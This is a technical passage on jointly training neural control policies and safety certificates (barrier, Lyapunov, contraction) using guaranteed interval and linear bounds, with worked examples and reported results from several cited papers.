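Clement and colleagues also replaced the region search with uniform random sampling. For the pendulum, random sampling needed only about a quarter more training iterations. For the robot arm, it produced no proof within 5,000 iterations, while region search needed about 2,100. In six dimensions, the remaining violations presumably take up too little of the space for random samples to hit them often.

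All these results are for a fixed policy. In joint training, every policy update could move the regions of violations, so the method would have to search for them more often. Clement and colleagues didn't test whether the method would keep its advantage under joint training.

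## Training on guaranteed bounds instead of samples

The counterexample loop trains on single states and attempts a proof afterwards. It is also possible to build the proof into the loss. Training then divides the domain, a box containing all the states of interest, into smaller boxes called *cells*. For each condition and each cell q, it calculates a number U(q) that the violation can't exceed at any state in the cell. The loss is

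sum over all conditions and cells of max(0, U(q)).

Unlike the earlier hinge losses, which had terms only for sampled states, this loss covers every state in the domain, including those no policy has visited.

In the braking-car example, the flaw in h = d − v stayed hidden because no early run went above 2 m/s. The line h = 0 runs through the cell with distances from 5.9 to 6.1 metres and speeds from 5.9 to 6.1 m/s, where ḣ is as low as 2 − 6.1 = −4.1 even under full braking. The cell therefore adds to the loss from the first update, before any car has driven that fast.

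### How a bound passes through a layer

The simplest way to calculate U(q) is to propagate intervals through the network. For example, a small network might have inputs d and v, two hidden neurons ReLU(d − v) and ReLU(v − 3), and an output y that adds the two neurons. In the cell, d ranges from 8 to 10 and v from 4 to 6.

- d − v is lowest at 8 − 6 = 2 and highest at 10 − 4 = 6.
- v − 3 lies between 1 and 3.
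- Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y lies between 2 + 1 = 3 and 6 + 3 = 9.

These bounds are correct but loose. In this cell y is d − 3, which lies between 5 and 7. The lower bound of 3 combines a speed of 6 in one neuron with a speed of 4 in the other, and no car has both speeds at once. If a condition required y ≥ 4, this cell would add 1 to the loss even though the condition holds everywhere in it.

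Smaller cells reduce the error. If we cut the speed range in half, the lower bound is 4 in both halves, and with four pieces it is 4.5. In this example, halving the cell width halves the error, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 20 pieces per axis, two state variables need 400 cells and five need 3.2 million.

Better arithmetic also reduces the error in the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used branch-and-bound verifier, uses that verifier's linear bounds instead of plain intervals. In the example, v then cancels, and the bounds are exactly 5 and 7. Some error remains in cells where a neuron switches between zero and its input, or where its activation curve bends.

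Either kind of bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. An update may lower the bound by reducing the violation itself or by making the networks easier to bound.

### What zero loss proves

No term in the loss is negative, so a loss of zero means U(q) ≤ 0 for every condition and cell. Since the cells cover the domain, the conditions hold at every state in it. This result doesn't depend on any distribution, unlike a generalisation bound, which only limits how often violations occur under a training distribution.

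Once the loss is zero, every condition holds throughout the domain, so the certificate has no errors for the policy to exploit. Like a verifier's proof, this guarantee covers only the current policy and certificate, and updating either network voids it until the loss is recalculated.

Like a verifier's proof, the result doesn't cover states outside the domain or errors in the dynamics model. For barrier functions, Li and colleagues' tutorial closes the first gap by requiring the box to contain the whole certified set.

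### A certificate for random disturbances

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of loss for systems with continuous random disturbances, such as an aircraft in gusty air. A policy usually can't rule out a violation in these systems, so the certificate guarantees a probability of completing the *reach-avoid* task, which means reaching a goal set before entering the unsafe set.

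With the sign reversed and the values rescaled, their conditions are

1. h ≥ p at every initial state,
2. h ≤ 0 at every unsafe state,
3. h ≤ 1 everywhere in the domain,
4. h rises on average at every state outside the goal and unsafe sets.

The policy then succeeds with probability at least p. A run ends when it enters the goal or the unsafe set, which must happen eventually because h can't keep rising on average without exceeding 1. The expected value of h at the end is at least its starting value, which is p or more. But h is at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in the unsafe set, so its expected final value can't exceed the probability of ending in the goal.

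For one state variable with drift f and noise strength σ, the average rate of change in condition 4 is

h′(s) f(s, π(s)) + ½ σ² h″(s).

The second term appears because noise pushes the state equally in both directions, and where h curves downwards, a push one way lowers h more than the opposite push raises it. The formula needs second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks, so Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid neurons for h. They write the formula as a second network that shares its weights with h, and pass intervals through that network too.

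The loss has one sum per condition. If a cell only partly overlaps the unsafe set, the whole cell has to satisfy condition 2. The edge of the domain counts as unsafe, so the guarantee treats a run that would leave the domain as a failure.

Kong and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a network that satisfies all the conditions with some slack has zero loss once the cells are small enough. Refining the cells therefore eventually makes the bounds tight enough to verify such a network, but the result doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

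### Splitting, merging and joint training

Training starts with fairly large cells. At regular intervals, it splits the cells with the largest remaining terms for each condition. To save memory, it also merges neighbouring cells that satisfy a condition with plenty of margin. Kong and colleagues choose the settings for this process by hand. If the margin for merging is too small, the merged cells may fail the condition again and undo earlier progress. If the loss for a condition stops falling before it reaches zero, they restart training with more initial cells.

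Joint training uses the same loss and updates both networks. The policy appears only in condition 4, through the drift f. As with the joint hinge loss, an update may improve the policy or just change h, but here an update that makes h wrong elsewhere in the domain raises the loss there. Both networks can start from ordinary sample-based training or reinforcement learning, and p can start low and rise in steps.

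Kong and colleagues trained policies and certificates together for four systems and reached their target of p = 0.95 in each.

| System | State variables | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that has to swing up with limited torque | 2 | 4.8 minutes | 3,944 |
| Test system whose noise grows with distance from the origin | 2 | 5.7 minutes | 1,681 |
| Lorenz system, chaotic without control | 3 | 3.9 hours | 68,502 |
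| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, from near-hover to forward flight | 3 | 22.8 hours | 167,411 |

In simulations, every run of all four reached the goal safely, so the 95% guarantee is probably conservative. The policies were small, with at most 64 hidden neurons, and the one for the Lorenz system was linear.

The method's reported practical limit of about five state variables comes from certifying a fixed policy. Joint training has only been shown to work with up to three. For the noisy test system, certifying a fixed policy took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. If a sixth variable multiplied the time by as much as the fifth did, certification would take about five weeks.

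### Accepting a small unguaranteed region

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a *scenario method*, which uses random states instead of cells. It first trains both networks by any method, then freezes the policy and all of the certificate except its last layer. The certificate and its average rate of change are both linear in that layer's weights, so each sampled state adds only linear constraints. A linear program then finds the weights that give the highest p while satisfying the conditions at every sample.

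To ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the conditions fail on at most a share ε of the sampling distribution, the method needs

N ≥ 2 (log(1/δ) + m) / ε

samples, where m is the number of weights in the last layer. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula. With a million samples, a ten-variable version of the test system took 94 seconds. The result was p = 0.999994 and ε = 0.00013, with a confidence of all but one in a billion.

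The last step was necessary because, before it, the trained certificate violated a condition at one or more sampled states in every case study.

Kong and colleagues point out that the value of p holds only if the conditions are also true in the unguaranteed region. That region can be much wider than its share suggests. They draw 70% of their samples uniformly from the part of the domain outside the initial, goal and unsafe sets. With this sampling, a ten-dimensional cube with a share of 0.00013 is about 42% as wide as the domain along every axis. The region could also be a very thin wall that every run has to cross to reach the goal. Or it could be tiny or empty, since ε is only an upper limit.

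Suppose an engineer trains the policy further for reward against this certificate. The sampled check of condition 4 used the old policy's actions, so even the statistical guarantee no longer holds after the first update. The engineer could draw a million new states and solve the linear program again after each round of training. Even over 1,000 rounds, the chance that ε was wrong in any of them would be at most one in a million.

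The main difficulty is where the region lies, because ε, like the earlier statistical bound, applies to the sampling distribution and not to the states the policy visits. If passing through the region earns more reward, training can produce a policy that does so on every run. Solving the linear program again may then only move the errors elsewhere. This is a prediction that Kong and colleagues don't test, since they fix the policy before solving the linear program and don't train it afterwards.

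### Leaving the last cells to a verifier

The tutorial describes a less strict version called *certified training*. It also splits cells and minimises their bounds, but adds a loss for counterexamples found by gradient search. A verifier finishes the proof after training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* to train policies together with Lyapunov functions.

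Their training ended with between 94% and 99.9993% of the cells proved, depending on the system. The verifier then split the remaining cells further and proved them all. When training continues until every cell passes, an update that fixes one cell can break another that had already passed. Stopping early avoids this problem.

Certified training makes the networks much easier to verify. For a drone with six state variables, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for networks trained on counterexamples, and the certified region was 16 times as large. The tutorial reports a smaller speed-up, five times, for a drone of this kind. For a version with eight variables, including errors in the drone's estimate of its own state, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, but the verifier still had to process 2.7 billion pieces.

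Shi and colleagues handled systems with more dimensions than Kong and colleagues did, probably because they used tighter linear bounds, ran on GPUs and needed no second derivatives. They had to add a loss term that keeps the certified region large, because training could otherwise satisfy the Lyapunov conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Condition 1 partly protects barrier certificates from this shrinkage.

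### Ten variables with 100 cells

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a policy together with a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which any two runs of the system move closer together over time. For a drone with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds and ended with a loss of zero over the whole region. They needed only 100 cells to cover the region because they split just two of the variables, the roll and pitch angles.

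Part of the gain comes from rearranging formulas before bounding them. In a one-variable example, the system contracts if

2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)) ≤ 0,

where Θ describes the metric, Θ̇ is its rate of change, J measures how fast nearby states separate, and c is the required rate of contraction. With Θ from 0.5 to 1, Θ̇ from −2 to −1.5, J from −1 to 1 and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 0, which proves the condition. If we multiply out the brackets first, the same intervals give a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which proves nothing.

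In ten dimensions, the condition involves a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are intervals. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of interval endpoints, but Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem that reduces the number of matrices to check to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

However, contraction doesn't guarantee safety. Two runs approach each other only while they and the shortest path between them stay in the certified region, and the method doesn't prove that they stay there. In the simulations, some runs left the region and came back. The method also doesn't limit how strongly the policy may act, and it has no unsafe set, so a policy with this certificate could still fly into a wall.

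### Bounds only where h is zero

Kranzlmüller and colleagues use guaranteed bounds to train a barrier certificate h for a system with fixed dynamics, without training a policy. In continuous time, a run can leave the certified set only by passing through a state where h = 0, so it is enough to prove that h is rising at those states. Their method repeatedly splits the domain and discards every piece in which h provably has no zero. It then bounds the rate of change of h on the remaining pieces. Instead of boxes, it uses *zonotopes*, shapes with parallel opposite faces that can represent some of the dependencies between variables.

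It found a valid certificate in all ten training runs on each of 13 benchmarks, with up to nine state variables. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while Fossil's counterexample loop took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. On one two-variable system, it took 19 seconds and Fossil took 0.1. The larger nonpolynomial benchmarks seem easy, since Fossil solved each in a single round. The choice of network also mattered a lot, and some combinations of network and splitting settings never succeeded.

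Checking only these states might suit joint training, because training could then optimize the policy for reward deep inside the certified set without these checks. But every policy update would change the dynamics, and the method would also have to bound the policy network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues didn't test the method with joint training.

### Thousands of variables in a special case

The limit of about five variables doesn't apply to every kind of system. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) jointly trained a policy and certificate for a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators in 395.6 seconds. Zero loss again proved that the certificate was valid. The method needed a simulator but not the system's equations.

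Their systems are *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Raising a variable of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe, as when more cars enter an overcrowded road. They choose a certificate that never rises when a variable does. The extreme values in a cell then occur at two opposite corners, so evaluating those corners replaces the interval calculation, and 9,007 simulator samples were enough for the 9,000 variables.

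The braking car fits this pattern if we use the negative of the distance as a state variable and acceleration as the input. But the policy side of the problem is easy in a monotone system because the lowest input is always the safest, so full braking at every state is as safe as any policy can be. The trained policy has to be monotone too, so it cannot brake harder as the wall gets closer. The oscillator result is strong evidence that certificates can scale when the dynamics have the right structure, but weak evidence about joint training with a policy whose reward draws it towards the boundary.
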